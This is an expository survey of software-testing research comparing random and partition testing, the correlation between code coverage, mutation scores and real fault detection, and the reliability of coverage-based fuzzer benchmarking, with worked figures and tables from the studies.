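In the late 1970s, one textbook dismissed random testing as probably the poorest method available, while another recommended it for a program's final tests. In 1984, Duran and Ntafos used simulations to compare random testing with partition testing, which divides a program's inputs into groups and tests inputs from each. They gave each group a 2% chance that nearly all its inputs would cause failures and a 98% chance that fewer than 5% would. Partition testing did only slightly better than random testing with the same number of tests,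 and 100 random tests did better than 50 partition tests.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990) found this so counterintuitive that they tried many variations in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*. In one case with 25 groups, one test from each group found a failure 75% of the time, versus 66% for 25 random tests. In every variation of the original model, random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing, so a modest number of extra random tests could make up the difference.

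Partition testing did much better once Hamlet and Taylor changed the model so that failures could occur in groups of inputs that random testing seldom reaches. They simulated 24 such groups alongside one large, easily reached group. For programs that rarely failed overall, partition testing was clearly better when each seldom-reached group had at least a 1% chance that all its inputs would fail, but random testing was better when that chance fell to 0.1%.

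Gutjahr (1999) argued that comparisons that assume fixed failure rates systematically favor random testing, because testers do not know the rates in advance. In a simple example, each of two groups independently has an 8% chance of failing on all its inputs and otherwise never fails. One test from each group detects a failure with probability 0.154, whatever the sizes of the groups. If each group has 50 inputs, the probability for two random tests is 0.117, because half the time they land in the same group and the second test adds nothing. If the groups have 1 and 99 inputs, the probability for two random tests is 0.081.

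The split into 1 and 99 nearly doubles the chance of detection here, although it was the worst choice in the table, where the tester knew that the single input was harmless. Covering rarely executed code makes sense if it is about as likely to be faulty as frequently executed code. A fault in rarely executed code may affect few ordinary users, but an attacker can seek it out.

Whether systematic testing beats random testing also depends on how long each test takes. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) compares random testing with an ideal systematic tester, which divides the inputs into groups containing only failing inputs or only passing ones and never tests a group twice. Both testers aim to sample groups that together contain 90% of all inputs. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, the systematic tester must take less than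 41 milliseconds per test to reach that goal first.

Whichever method the tester uses, a modest number of passing tests is weak evidence that a program is reliable. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that a program must pass about 4.6 million tests, drawn at random from its normal use, to give 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a million runs. If a program passes one test from each of 100 groups, the tester can be highly confident only that it fails less than about once in 25 runs.

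### Inputs that fail together

Hamlet and Taylor call a group of inputs homogeneous if all of them fail or all of them pass. One test is then enough to judge the whole group. The inputs that reach a given coverage unit are rarely close to homogeneous. In the receipt function, orders of nearly every size reach line 6, but only one-item orders with a free item cause a crash.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, propose a way to measure how closely a coverage unit is tied to a particular fault. Their "probabilistic coupling" is the chance that a test which covers the unit also detects the fault. If two tests cover a unit and one of them detects the fault, the coupling is 0.5. For the forgotten coupon, with the same assumptions as before, the coupling depends heavily on how finely the tester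 divides the inputs:

| Coverage unit | Chance that a test covering it detects the fault |
|---|---|
| Line 3 runs | 1/8 |
| The condition on line 3 is false | 1/4 |
| The condition on line 3 is false and the customer wants the price per item | 1/2 |
| A coupon holder without a membership wants the price per item | 1 |

The first three units come from the faulty code. The last has to come from the specification, because the condition on line 3 does not include coupons and no criterion based on it would require one. Hamlet and Taylor likewise consider groups based on specifications particularly good at exposing missing logic, which they describe as the most common programming mistake.

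Partition testing helps when failures are much more common in one group than in the program as a whole. Homogeneity alone is not enough, because a group that consists of one harmless input is perfectly homogeneous, and testing it wastes a test. Not every input in a useful group has to fail. When Hamlet and Taylor let the failure rates of their bad groups range down to 20% instead of 90%, partition testing lost at most 22% of its effectiveness.

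Coverage therefore helps to the extent that inputs that cover the same unit tend to fail together. The same condition applies to scenarios that share a category in a behavioral audit. The calculations for separate groups apply only roughly to statement coverage, because its groups overlap. For example, every input to a function executes the function's first statement. Hamlet and Taylor suggest treating each overlap as a separate group, which for statement coverage produces groups much like those of path coverage.

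Any program has ideal groups, which could be formed by putting together the inputs that trigger each fault, but this requires already knowing the faults. Hamlet and Taylor's practical alternative is "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code that is likely to be wrong: routines by the least experienced programmer, routines with a history of failures, late changes to the design, or anything that makes a developer uneasy. A team using branch coverage could require several different tests for each branch in those routines and only one per branch elsewhere.

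## Experiments on test suites: does coverage predict fault detection?

The usefulness of coverage depends on how often inputs that cover the same code fail together. This varies between programs, so researchers can't work it out from theory alone and have tried to measure it. They take many test suites and check whether those with higher coverage detect more faults. Two large studies of this kind appeared at the same conference in 2014. One concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of a suite's ability to find faults, while the other found that the simplest kind of coverage predicts it well.

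### 31,000 random suites from five programs

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, used five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines, each with between 628 and 7,947 tests written by its developers. For each program, they drew 1,000 random suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, and so on through 30, 100 and larger sizes, up to 3,000 tests where the program had enough. This gave them 31,000 suites in all.

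For each suite, they measured statement coverage, branch coverage and modified condition coverage, which is related to MC/DC but requires every combination of the conditions in a decision. They measured fault detection with two mutant scores. The raw score is the share of all mutants that a suite kills, and the normalized score is the share it kills of the mutants in code it executes. Suppose a program has 100 mutants. Suite A executes the code containing 50 of them and kills 40, while suite B executes the code containing 60 and kills 42. B has the higher raw score (42% against 40%), but A has the higher normalized score (80% against 70%).

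They compared coverage with these scores using Kendall's tau. Among all pairs of suites that aren't tied, tau is the share in which the suite with more coverage also has the higher score, minus the share in which it has the lower one. A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. At 0.8, the suite with more coverage has the higher score in 90% of these pairs.

The table gives the results for statement coverage when suites of all sizes are compared together:

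| Program | Tests in full suite | Tau with raw score | Tau with normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 1,415 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure | 7,947 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 628 | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 1,764 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 3,857 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

HSQLDB has a negative value because its high-coverage suites contained tests that ran a lot of code but killed few of the mutants in it.

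These figures are hard to interpret because a suite of 300 tests nearly always executes more code and kills more mutants than a suite of three. Anything else that grows with the number of tests, such as running time, would also seem to predict fault detection. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore repeated the comparison among suites of the same size, and the correlations always fell. They were generally moderate (0.4 to 0.7 on the study's scale) with the raw score and below 0.4 with the normalized score. The size of the drop varied widely between programs. With the raw score, the correlation fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, and from at least 0.80 to about zero for Joda Time.

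Stricter kinds of coverage added little, since all three kinds ranked the suites in nearly the same order, with a tau of 0.91 or 0.92 between any two. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggested that the aviation rule requiring MC/DC may therefore raise costs without necessarily raising quality. Their data support this only weakly, because the rule requires complete coverage, while even the full developer-written suites in the study reached only 9% to 70% modified condition coverage, and the random suites were subsets of those.

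### An objection to the normalized score

The normalized score counts only the mutants that a suite reaches. It therefore measures how thoroughly the suite tests the code it runs, not how much code it runs, which is what coverage measures.

*Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite Effectiveness?*, an essay by a researcher in mutation testing, uses a thought experiment to illustrate the problem. If tests were perfect and killed every mutant they reached, every suite would have a normalized score of 1. Coverage could not correlate with that score, even though more coverage would always mean more dead mutants.

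The essay is also wrong to claim that the correlation dropped only for the normalized score. The raw correlations fell too, though usually by less. The raw score is the better guide to how many faults a suite will find, and coverage kept a moderate correlation with it on most of the programs.

### One suite from each of 200 programs

In *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) looked at many programs with one suite each. They started with 1,254 Java projects on GitHub, of which 729 had tests. Many of those did not build, had failing tests or took more than an hour to analyze, which left just over 200 projects for each comparison. Gopinath and colleagues also ran Randoop, a random test generator, to get a second suite for each project.

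The table shows how well coverage predicted the mutation score, the share of mutants killed. R² is the proportion of the variation in mutation scores that the prediction accounts for. Block coverage counts each stretch of code without branches once, whatever its length.

| Coverage | R², developers' suites | Tau, developers' suites | R², generated suites | Tau, generated suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
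| Statement | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Block | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Branch | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Path | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The R² of 0.94 is less impressive than it looks. Gopinath and colleagues forced their prediction line through zero because a suite with no coverage kills no mutants. R² then compares the line with a guess of zero for every project, instead of with the average score. If two projects scored 0.4 and 0.6 and the line predicted 0.5 for both, this R² would be 0.96 and the usual R² would be 0, since the line does not distinguish the projects. Tau does not have this problem, and at 0.82 it still shows a strong relationship.

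Once the model included statement coverage, project size, code complexity and suite size added nothing to the prediction, although suite size did make a difference in the model based on branch coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes were not convinced by the finding on suite size, because coverage and suite size rise together, so a model that already contains coverage may gain nothing from size even if size matters.

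The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they address different questions. A researcher comparing two test generators wants to know which of several suites for one program will find more faults, while a developer usually has one suite and wants to know whether it needs more work. Gopinath and colleagues had the developer in mind. Their projects ranged from almost untested to almost fully covered, and coverage easily separates those extremes. Suites of 100 tests drawn from the same program may differ by only a few percentage points of coverage, and differences that small are a much poorer guide to which suite will find more faults.

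Their own data show something similar in the 41 projects whose suites had at least 80% statement coverage, where tau fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Coverage was useful for distinguishing neglected projects from well-tested ones, but much less useful for ranking the well-tested ones.

Gopinath and colleagues suggest that statement coverage did best because a branch with ten statements has more places to put a mutant than a branch with one, yet branch coverage counts them the same. In their data, the number of mutants in a project closely followed its number of statements. If mutants were spread evenly over the code and tests killed every mutant they reached, the mutation score would equal statement coverage. Some of the correlation between the two therefore comes from where the tool puts the mutants. Real faults are less evenly spread. Inozemtseva and Holmes note that in object-oriented programs,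 most faults are usually in a few components.

### Do mutants behave like real faults?

Both 2014 studies used mutants in place of real faults. Andrews (2005) had found that mutants resemble real faults, while faults planted by hand seem harder to detect than real ones. The real faults in that study all came from one C program of about 6,000 lines.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, gathered a much larger sample. They found 1,179 candidate bug fixes in the histories of five Java programs, kept those for which a test failed before the fix and passed after it, and removed unrelated edits. This left 357 real faults, which became the basis of Defects4J, a widely used collection.

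For each fault, the study compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposes it, which gave 480 pairs of suites. A sensitive measure of fault detection should usually rise when that test is added. Statement coverage rose in only 222 pairs (46%), while the mutation score rose in 362 (75%). In more than half of the pairs, the test that exposed a real bug executed no statement that the other tests had missed. Coverage of the relevant classes was already high, so a new test had little code left to reach.

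Just and colleagues call a fault coupled to a mutant if the test that exposes the fault also kills that mutant and the other tests do not. They found that 73% of the real faults were coupled to at least one mutant. Stronger or additional kinds of mutant could have represented another 32 faults. The remaining 63, or about 17%, had no obvious counterpart among small edits. In most of these, the programmer had used a wrong algorithm. In one of the others, the programmer checked whether either of two numbers was zero by testing whether their product was zero. This check can fail because the product of two large integers can exceed the largest value that the program can store and come out as zero.

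Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 suites with automatic tools. Mutation scores generally correlated moderately to strongly with the detection of real faults. On four of the five programs, this correlation was significantly stronger than the one for statement coverage. Later work supports the link between mutants and real faults. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) lists a 2021 confirmation at Google and a 2022 study that found high rates of coupling in an enlarged version of Defects4J.

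Just and colleagues had not fixed the number of tests, but Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) did in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, which used 231 of the Defects4J faults and 68 faults from four C programs. For each fault, they pooled the available tests and drew 10,000 random suites of varying size, then another 10,000 at each of 20 fixed sizes. Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied, but fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when it was fixed. Mutation scores appeared to have the same weakness that Inozemtseva and Holmes had found in coverage.

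The same study also shows that a measure can correlate weakly with fault detection and still be a useful target. Among suites of equal size, Papadakis and colleagues compared the 10% that had the highest mutation scores with randomly selected ones. The top 10% were significantly better at detecting 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. For those faults, the chance of detection was higher by an average of 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C.

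Part of the explanation is that most mutants are unrelated to a given fault. Half of the real faults had at least one mutant that behaved almost exactly like them, meaning nearly the same tests detected both. But only about 1% of all mutants behaved even moderately like the fault in question, and the rest add noise to the score.

### The dispute over fixing the number of tests

By 2020, there were two pairs of studies whose findings seemed to conflict. Gopinath and colleagues found that suite size hardly mattered for coverage, whereas Inozemtseva and Holmes found that it mattered a great deal. Just and colleagues disagreed with Papadakis and colleagues about mutants in much the same way. Chen and colleagues, who included Gopinath, Holmes and Just, set out to resolve both conflicts.

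They argue that suite size is not a confounder. A confounder is a third factor that produces a misleading correlation between two others, as hot weather does between ice cream sales and sunburn. If size were a confounder, adding tests would raise both coverage and fault detection, and coverage itself would have no effect on fault detection. But a correlation that shrinks when size is fixed also fits other explanations. A developer may notice an unexecuted branch and write a test for it, so pursuing coverage makes the suite both larger and better at detecting faults. Or a developer who wants to test well may increase size, coverage and fault detection together.

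The mutation researcher's essay gives two examples. If a developer copies every test in a suite, the suite doubles in size but covers no more code and detects no more faults. Improving an existing test so that it reaches more code can raise both coverage and fault detection without adding any tests.

Chen and colleagues also argue that experimenters should not hold the number of tests constant. Developers do not set out to write exactly 100 tests, and they do not pick tests at random. The number of tests is also an inconsistent measure of size, because one test may execute a few instructions and another several million, and a developer can merge ten tests into one without changing what they check. When coverage and size rise together, holding size constant removes much of the variation in coverage. If size determines coverage exactly, no variation remains, and the correlation between coverage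 and fault detection cannot be calculated.

A further problem arises when the outcome is a yes or no, such as whether a suite detects one particular fault. Correlation coefficients normally range up to 1, but here the maximum is lower. If p is the share of suites that detect the fault, and the mutation scores follow a normal distribution, the highest possible correlation is:

r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

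Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The maximum correlation is about 0.80 when half the suites detect the fault, 0.58 when 10% or 90% do, and 0.27 when 1% or 99% do. A correlation of 0.27 is weak on the usual scale, but when only 1% or as many as 99% of suites detect the fault, it means that coverage predicts detection perfectly.

This happens easily. For example, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool for the Closure compiler detected one particular fault. If a random suite contains a tenth of the pool, each of those 23 tests has about a 10% chance of being in it. The chance that the suite includes none of them is about 0.9²³, or 9%, so 91% of such suites detect the fault and the correlation cannot exceed 0.56. Over 99% of suites twice as large detect it.

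Chen and colleagues compared this fault with three others. The table shows the correlation between mutation score and detection when every suite contains the same share of the pool, and when the share varies at random between 0 and 20%:

| Fault | Tests that detect it | Fixed at 5% | Fixed at 10% | Fixed at 20% | Varying, 0–20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart-24 | 1,998 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
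| Math-6 | 152 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Closure-100 | 23 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Lang-51 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.39 |

The correlations for the first two faults are zero because practically every suite of those sizes detected the fault, leaving almost no variation to predict. They don't show that mutation scores are useless. For Lang-51, which only one test detects, fixing the size made the correlation stronger. If size were a confounder that accounted for the relationship, fixing it should have weakened the correlation for all four faults.

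This is a serious criticism of the low correlations that Papadakis and colleagues reported. It applies less to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of thousands of mutants that a suite killed rather than whether it detected one fault. The cap on the correlation therefore does not explain why their figures fell. Their study is still open to the other objections, that fixing suite size narrows the range of coverage and that random subsets are a poor model of how developers build suites.

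### Selecting tests by coverage, by mutants or at random

Chen and colleagues still wanted to compare suites with equal numbers of tests, since a criterion that requires more tests will usually produce suites that find more faults. They used the criterion to select the tests for a suite, then compared that suite with a random one of the same size.

They used the 231 Defects4J faults that Papadakis and colleagues had studied, together with the developers' own tests. To build a suite by coverage, they went through the tests in random order and kept each one that executed code no earlier test had executed. To build a suite by mutants, they kept each test that killed a mutant no earlier test had killed. They did this 100 times for every fault and recorded after each addition whether the suite detected the fault.

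Averaged over all the faults, both methods beat random selection with the same number of tests. Selecting by coverage was at least as good as selecting by mutants until no test could add coverage. After that, mutants were more useful, because a suite can reach full coverage and still leave many mutants undetected. The best method at every stage was to start with coverage and switch to mutants at that point. Google has adopted a similar arrangement for practical reasons.

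Random suites with higher coverage are thus only moderately better at detecting faults than others of the same size, while suites built to increase coverage are better than random ones. The first result concerns coverage as a score, and the second concerns coverage as a guide to choosing tests. Tests that execute a lot of code are more likely to add coverage, so the suites built for coverage probably contained longer tests than the random ones. Some of their advantage may have required extra running time, which a count of tests does not include.

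In the same experiment, the selected suites matched the coverage of the complete set of tests they came from but were substantially less likely to detect the fault. Most suites that preserved the mutation score could still detect the fault. A developer who deletes every test that adds no coverage would therefore lose tests that find real bugs, with no change in the coverage report.

### What remains of the 2014 headline

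The finding in the title of Inozemtseva and Holmes's paper is still treated as settled. *Silent Success* (2026), a paper about software checks that passed without having run, cites it as having established that coverage is a weak proxy for what a suite can decide. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that among random suites of equal size for the same program, coverage is an unreliable guide to which one kills more mutants, and on some programs no guide at all. Coverage is still informative where the correlation is moderate. At a tau of 0.5, the suite with more coverage kills more mutants in three out of four pairs.

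Inozemtseva and Holmes recommended coverage for finding under-tested parts of a program, but they objected to using a fixed percentage as a quality target. Later work with real faults supports their objection.

The relationship may also change near full coverage. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarizes a study by Chekam and colleagues in which the rate of fault detection increased significantly only at high levels of coverage. Random subsets of a developer's suite rarely reach such levels, so the 2014 experiment could have missed this effect. Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledged this but replied that a relationship that appears only above 90% coverage would be of no use to most developers. By contrast, according to *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction* (2026), two case studies by Mockus and colleagues found no sign of diminishing returns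 from additional coverage in reducing the potential for faults.

Coverage is a weaker predictor of fault detection in studies of bugs that developers fixed after the tests were written. Papadakis and colleagues describe one such study, in which Ahmed and colleagues correlated coverage and mutation scores with later bug fixes in the same code. Both correlations were in the expected direction, but weak.

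*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026), the closest recent replication of Inozemtseva and Holmes, used tests written by language models and added real bugs. Across randomly combined suites from several models, statement coverage correlated with the share of real bugs detected at 0.37 or 0.47, depending on how the results were aggregated. The number of tests was only weakly related to bug detection, so suite size is unlikely to explain the whole correlation.

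In these comparisons, the models wrote their tests from the corrected version of each method, but a developer who asks for tests usually has only the buggy version. A model that sees the buggy version may treat the bug as intended behavior and write a test that covers the faulty line but expects the wrong result, so the test would pass.

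## Experiments on fuzzing campaigns: do coverage and bug counts agree?

In those experiments, the test suites were complete before anyone graded them. A fuzzer keeps producing tests for as long as it runs, so its coverage and bug count both grow over time. Researchers who develop fuzzers need to know whether a new one is better than the old ones. Counting bugs takes a lot of work, because most programs contain few that a fuzzer can find, so many researchers compare coverage instead. This works only if the fuzzer that covers more code usually also finds more bugs.

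### Ten fuzzers on 24 programs

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, tested whether coverage and bug counts agree using ten fuzzers, including AFL, AFL++, AFLFast, libFuzzer and honggfuzz. They ran each fuzzer 20 times on each of 24 C programs, for 23 hours each time, which took about 13 years of processor time. Because most program versions in OSS-Fuzz have no bugs, they chose at random from versions with a history of many bugs.

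The bugs were real ones that nobody had listed in advance. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports, many of them about the same bug. Software sorted the reports into 409 groups by type of crash and the last three functions active at the time. Two engineers then reviewed the groups by hand and identified 235 distinct bugs. No fuzzer found a bug in seven of the 24 programs, despite 200 runs of 23 hours on each program.

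On the other 17 programs, coverage and bug counts rose together. The correlation averaged 0.91 and ranged from 0.61 for the version-control library libgit2 to almost 1 for the data library Arrow. But when Böhme and colleagues ranked the ten fuzzers on each program, once by coverage and once by bugs found, the two rankings agreed only moderately, at 0.50. After one hour of fuzzing, the agreement was 0.38.

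### How a correlation of 0.91 can go with an agreement of 0.50

Both figures use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For n fuzzers without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a fuzzer's two ranks. With ten fuzzers, a value of 0.50 means that the two ranks typically differ by about three places. The fuzzer with the best coverage might come fourth for bugs.

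The correlation and the agreement differ because they come from different comparisons. For the correlation, Böhme and colleagues used coverage and bug counts from throughout the campaigns, which they measured every 15 minutes. For the agreement, they compared the fuzzers with each other at the same moment. The table shows invented figures for two fuzzers on one program:

| Time | Branches, fuzzer A | Branches, fuzzer B | Bugs, fuzzer A | Bugs, fuzzer B |
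|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4,100 | 4,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 hours | 4,400 | 4,300 | 3 | 4 |
| 23 hours | 4,700 | 4,600 | 5 | 6 |

Across these six pairs of numbers, the correlation between branches and bugs is 0.83. For either fuzzer alone, it is 1. Yet A has more coverage than B at every point and finds fewer bugs, so anyone who chose between them by coverage would choose the one that finds fewer bugs.

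During a run, the number of branches covered and the number of bugs found can only rise or stay the same, so a strong correlation between them is nearly guaranteed. Hours elapsed would also correlate strongly with bugs found, but it can't show which fuzzer is better, because at any given moment every fuzzer has been running for the same number of hours. The number of tests caused a similar problem in the studies of developers' test suites.

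A ranking also treats a lead of one branch like a lead of a thousand. Böhme and colleagues therefore also compared the fuzzers in pairs, counting only statistically significant differences. The share of programs on which the fuzzer that did better on coverage did worse on bugs was still usually 10% to 20%. It fell to about 4% with the strictest threshold for both measures, but only 11 of the 45 pairs differed clearly enough on enough programs to be included.

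A researcher who has only coverage data cannot apply that filter, because it requires bug counts. When Böhme and colleagues applied the strictest threshold to coverage alone, the verdicts from coverage and bug counts differed on about 18% of the programs. A coin toss would be wrong half the time, so coverage is informative, but a fuzzer with clearly higher coverage does not always find more bugs.

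### New bugs after coverage has levelled off

The fuzzers reached most of the branches they covered in 23 hours within the first 15 minutes, partly because each run started from example inputs that exercised much of the program.

Bugs took longer to find than branches. Within a program, the number of bugs grew roughly exponentially with the number of branches, so a hundred new branches late in a run came with more new bugs than a hundred early ones. Böhme and colleagues expect that a fuzzer could keep finding bugs even if it reached no new branches. They cite *Is Branch Coverage a Good Measure of Testing Effectiveness?* (Wei, Meyer and Oriol, 2010), which reports an experiment on random testing. More than half of the bugs turned up in the last two thirds of the testing, when branch coverage had almost levelled off, rising only from 90% to 94%.

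Saturation also makes fuzzers harder to tell apart. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) compares ways of measuring fuzzers and reports that the coverage of most fuzzers levels off early and stays similar. The paper instead divides the number of bugs found by the number of times the fuzzer ran the program. Raw bug counts varied more and depended heavily on how many bugs each program contained.

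A fuzzer can find new bugs in code it has already covered, because detecting a fault takes more than reaching it. Magma, a benchmark of real programs with known bugs, separately records whether a fuzzer reaches the faulty code and whether it triggers the bug there. In *The Impact of Magma*, Hazimeh (2026) presents this distinction as a way to compare fuzzers in more detail than a single count allows. For example, two fuzzers with identical coverage could reach the same 20 bugs, but one might trigger 15 of them and the other only 5.

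Böhme and colleagues still consider increasing coverage an excellent goal for a running fuzzer, because bugs are too rare to guide the search. For comparing fuzzers, they recommend reporting both coverage and bugs found.

### How repeatable is a ranking?

The 2022 study used the number of bugs as the standard for judging coverage. But a ranking by bugs can also be unreliable. Of the 17 programs in which the fuzzers found bugs, several had only one known bug, so the ranking on those programs depends entirely on how often each fuzzer happened to find it.

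Madadi, Lee, Böhme and colleagues examined this in *In Bugs We Trust?* (July 2026). They borrowed a method that psychologists use to check whether a test gives consistent results. A teacher could, for example, split an exam's questions at random into two halves and rank the students on each. If the two rankings are similar, the exam probably measures something stable about the students. If they are very different, a student's rank depends mostly on which questions came up.

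For fuzzers, the benchmark programs take the place of the questions:

1. Split the benchmarks at random into two equal halves.
2. On each half, rank the fuzzers by their average rank across its benchmarks.
3. Calculate Spearman's correlation between the two rankings.
4. Repeat this for thousands of different splits and take the average.

The result is called the mean split-half reliability. Madadi and colleagues calculated it first by ranking the fuzzers by coverage on both halves, then by bugs on both halves. They also ranked the fuzzers by coverage on one half and by bugs on the other, to see how well coverage on one set of programs predicts the bug ranking on another.

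They used two sets of data. The first was the 2022 data from FuzzBench, Google's benchmarking platform, cut down to nine fuzzers and 16 benchmarks. The second came from new runs of eight fuzzers on 18 Magma benchmarks, again with 20 runs of 23 hours for each combination. Magma's designers collected bugs found in older versions of nine programs and put 138 of them back into newer versions.

| First half ranked by | Second half ranked by | FuzzBench | Magma |
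|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, ranking fuzzers by the bugs they found in half of the programs poorly predicted their bug ranking on the other half. A fuzzer that came first on one half often came fourth to sixth on the other. Coverage predicted the bug ranking on the second half much better than the bug ranking on the first half did (0.63 against 0.37). On Magma, which has more bugs per program, coverage and bugs were about equally good predictors.

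A measure can have high split-half reliability and still be useless. Ranking the fuzzers alphabetically, for example, would give the same order on both halves and so a perfect score of 1. The last row of the table matters most for coverage because it compares coverage with bugs.

Those values of 0.63 and 0.61 are also about as high as the reliability of the measures allows. When two measures have independent errors, their expected correlation is at most about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. This limit is √(0.84 × 0.37), or 0.56, for FuzzBench and 0.69 for Magma. The observed value for FuzzBench is slightly above its limit, which can happen because the formula is only approximate for rankings of a few tools. If the bug rankings were more stable, they would probably agree more closely with coverage.

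This makes the moderate agreement found in 2022 look less damaging to coverage, but does not fully explain it. Böhme and colleagues compared the two rankings on the same program, whereas Madadi and colleagues averaged over many programs and predicted the results on others. One fuzzer may really be better at finding the bugs in a particular program, even if it is worse overall. Coverage is a good way to choose a fuzzer for general use, but is less reliable for choosing one for a single program.

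The number of benchmarks matters a great deal. The next table shows the FuzzBench results when each half contains fewer programs:

| Benchmarks in each half | Coverage and coverage | Bugs and bugs | Coverage and bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

When each half contains only one benchmark, the ranking of fuzzers by bugs found on the first barely predicts the ranking on the second. Even coverage rankings are only weakly predictive with so few benchmarks. Results on two or three programs are therefore poor evidence that a new fuzzer is better in general, whether its developers report coverage or bugs.

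Stable rankings also save computing time. A researcher measuring coverage needs six of the 16 benchmarks for 0.9 agreement with the full FuzzBench ranking, while one counting bugs needs 13. When all the benchmarks are run, a ranking by coverage reaches 0.9 agreement with its final order after one hour, and a ranking by bugs after 21 hours.

The choice of fuzzers limits how far these results apply. Six of the nine on FuzzBench belong to the AFL family, and nearly all the fuzzers in both data sets use coverage as feedback. Coverage might be worse for comparing them with a fuzzer that focuses on triggering bugs in code it has already reached. On Magma, the eight fuzzers also split clearly into a strong group of four and a weak group of four, and telling those groups apart is easier than ranking similar fuzzers.

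The method itself works for any collection of tests that one can split in half, including the seed instructions of a behavioral audit.

### Fuzzers graded on planted faults

Known bugs can also bias a comparison of fuzzers. If AFL found many of the bugs in a collection, it will probably look good on that collection. Developers may also tune their fuzzers to a popular set of bugs, knowingly or not. Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, avoided these problems by automatically planting 141,278 small faults across seven fuzzing targets.

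A mutant counted as killed when an input made it fail but not the original program. Fuzzing every mutant separately would have taken far too long, so the researchers worked in two phases. First, they ran each fuzzer on the original program for 48 hours and replayed its saved inputs on the mutants, which killed the easy ones. The fuzzer then ran on the remaining mutants in one-hour sessions, each covering a group of mutants that were unlikely to interfere with each other.

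| Fuzzer | Mutants covered | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 30.9% | 8.8% |
| honggfuzz | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| libFuzzer | 25.9% | 7.5% |
| AFL | 24.6% | 8.4% |

The two measures give the same first and second place but rank libFuzzer and AFL differently. The difference comes from one target, the regular-expression library re2, where AFL crashed on most of the mutants. AFL covered fewer than half as many of re2's mutants as libFuzzer did but killed slightly more. Without re2, both totals rank the four fuzzers in the same order: AFL++, honggfuzz, AFL, libFuzzer.

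Four fuzzers are too few to show much about whether coverage and bug counts agree in general. Using mutants also makes coverage look like a somewhat better measure, as in the studies of test suites, because mutants are spread more evenly across the code than real bugs are.

The mutants show that fuzzers often reach a fault without detecting it. AFL++ killed only 28.3% of the mutants it covered. Across all the fuzzers, 97.5% of the kills came from the first phase, when the fuzzers were exploring the original program and got no feedback from mutants. More time hardly helped. When Görz and colleagues gave every fuzzer a full day on each of 690 surviving mutants, the fuzzers killed only three.

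The main obstacle was the oracle, which detected crashes but not other changes in behavior. Görz and colleagues examined 100 of these surviving mutants by hand. Eleven behaved exactly like the original program, so no test could have detected them, and five might have caused a crash. The other 84 changed what the program did but were unlikely to crash it.

A better oracle improved fault detection somewhat. With AddressSanitizer, which detects illegal memory access, AFL++ killed 34.2% of the mutants it covered, up from 28.3%. But it also covered fewer mutants, so the share of all mutants it killed rose only from 8.8% to 9.1%. A comparison by coverage alone would have favored the setup without AddressSanitizer, which killed fewer mutants.

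### Errors in the coverage count

Most researchers accept coverage figures without checking them. In *The Things That Count* (February 2026), Holl, Weiß and Borgolte examined how FuzzBench produces these figures and reported problems at every stage.

In the database SQLite, for example, the coverage tool reported that one branch had run about 18 quintillion times. To save work, the tool counts only some branches and calculates the others by subtraction. If a condition is checked ten times and is true six times, the tool records it as false four times. In SQLite, two threads updated the counters at the same moment and one update was lost, so the subtraction gave −1, which the tool stored as the largest number it can hold. Such an error can mark a branch as covered when it never ran.

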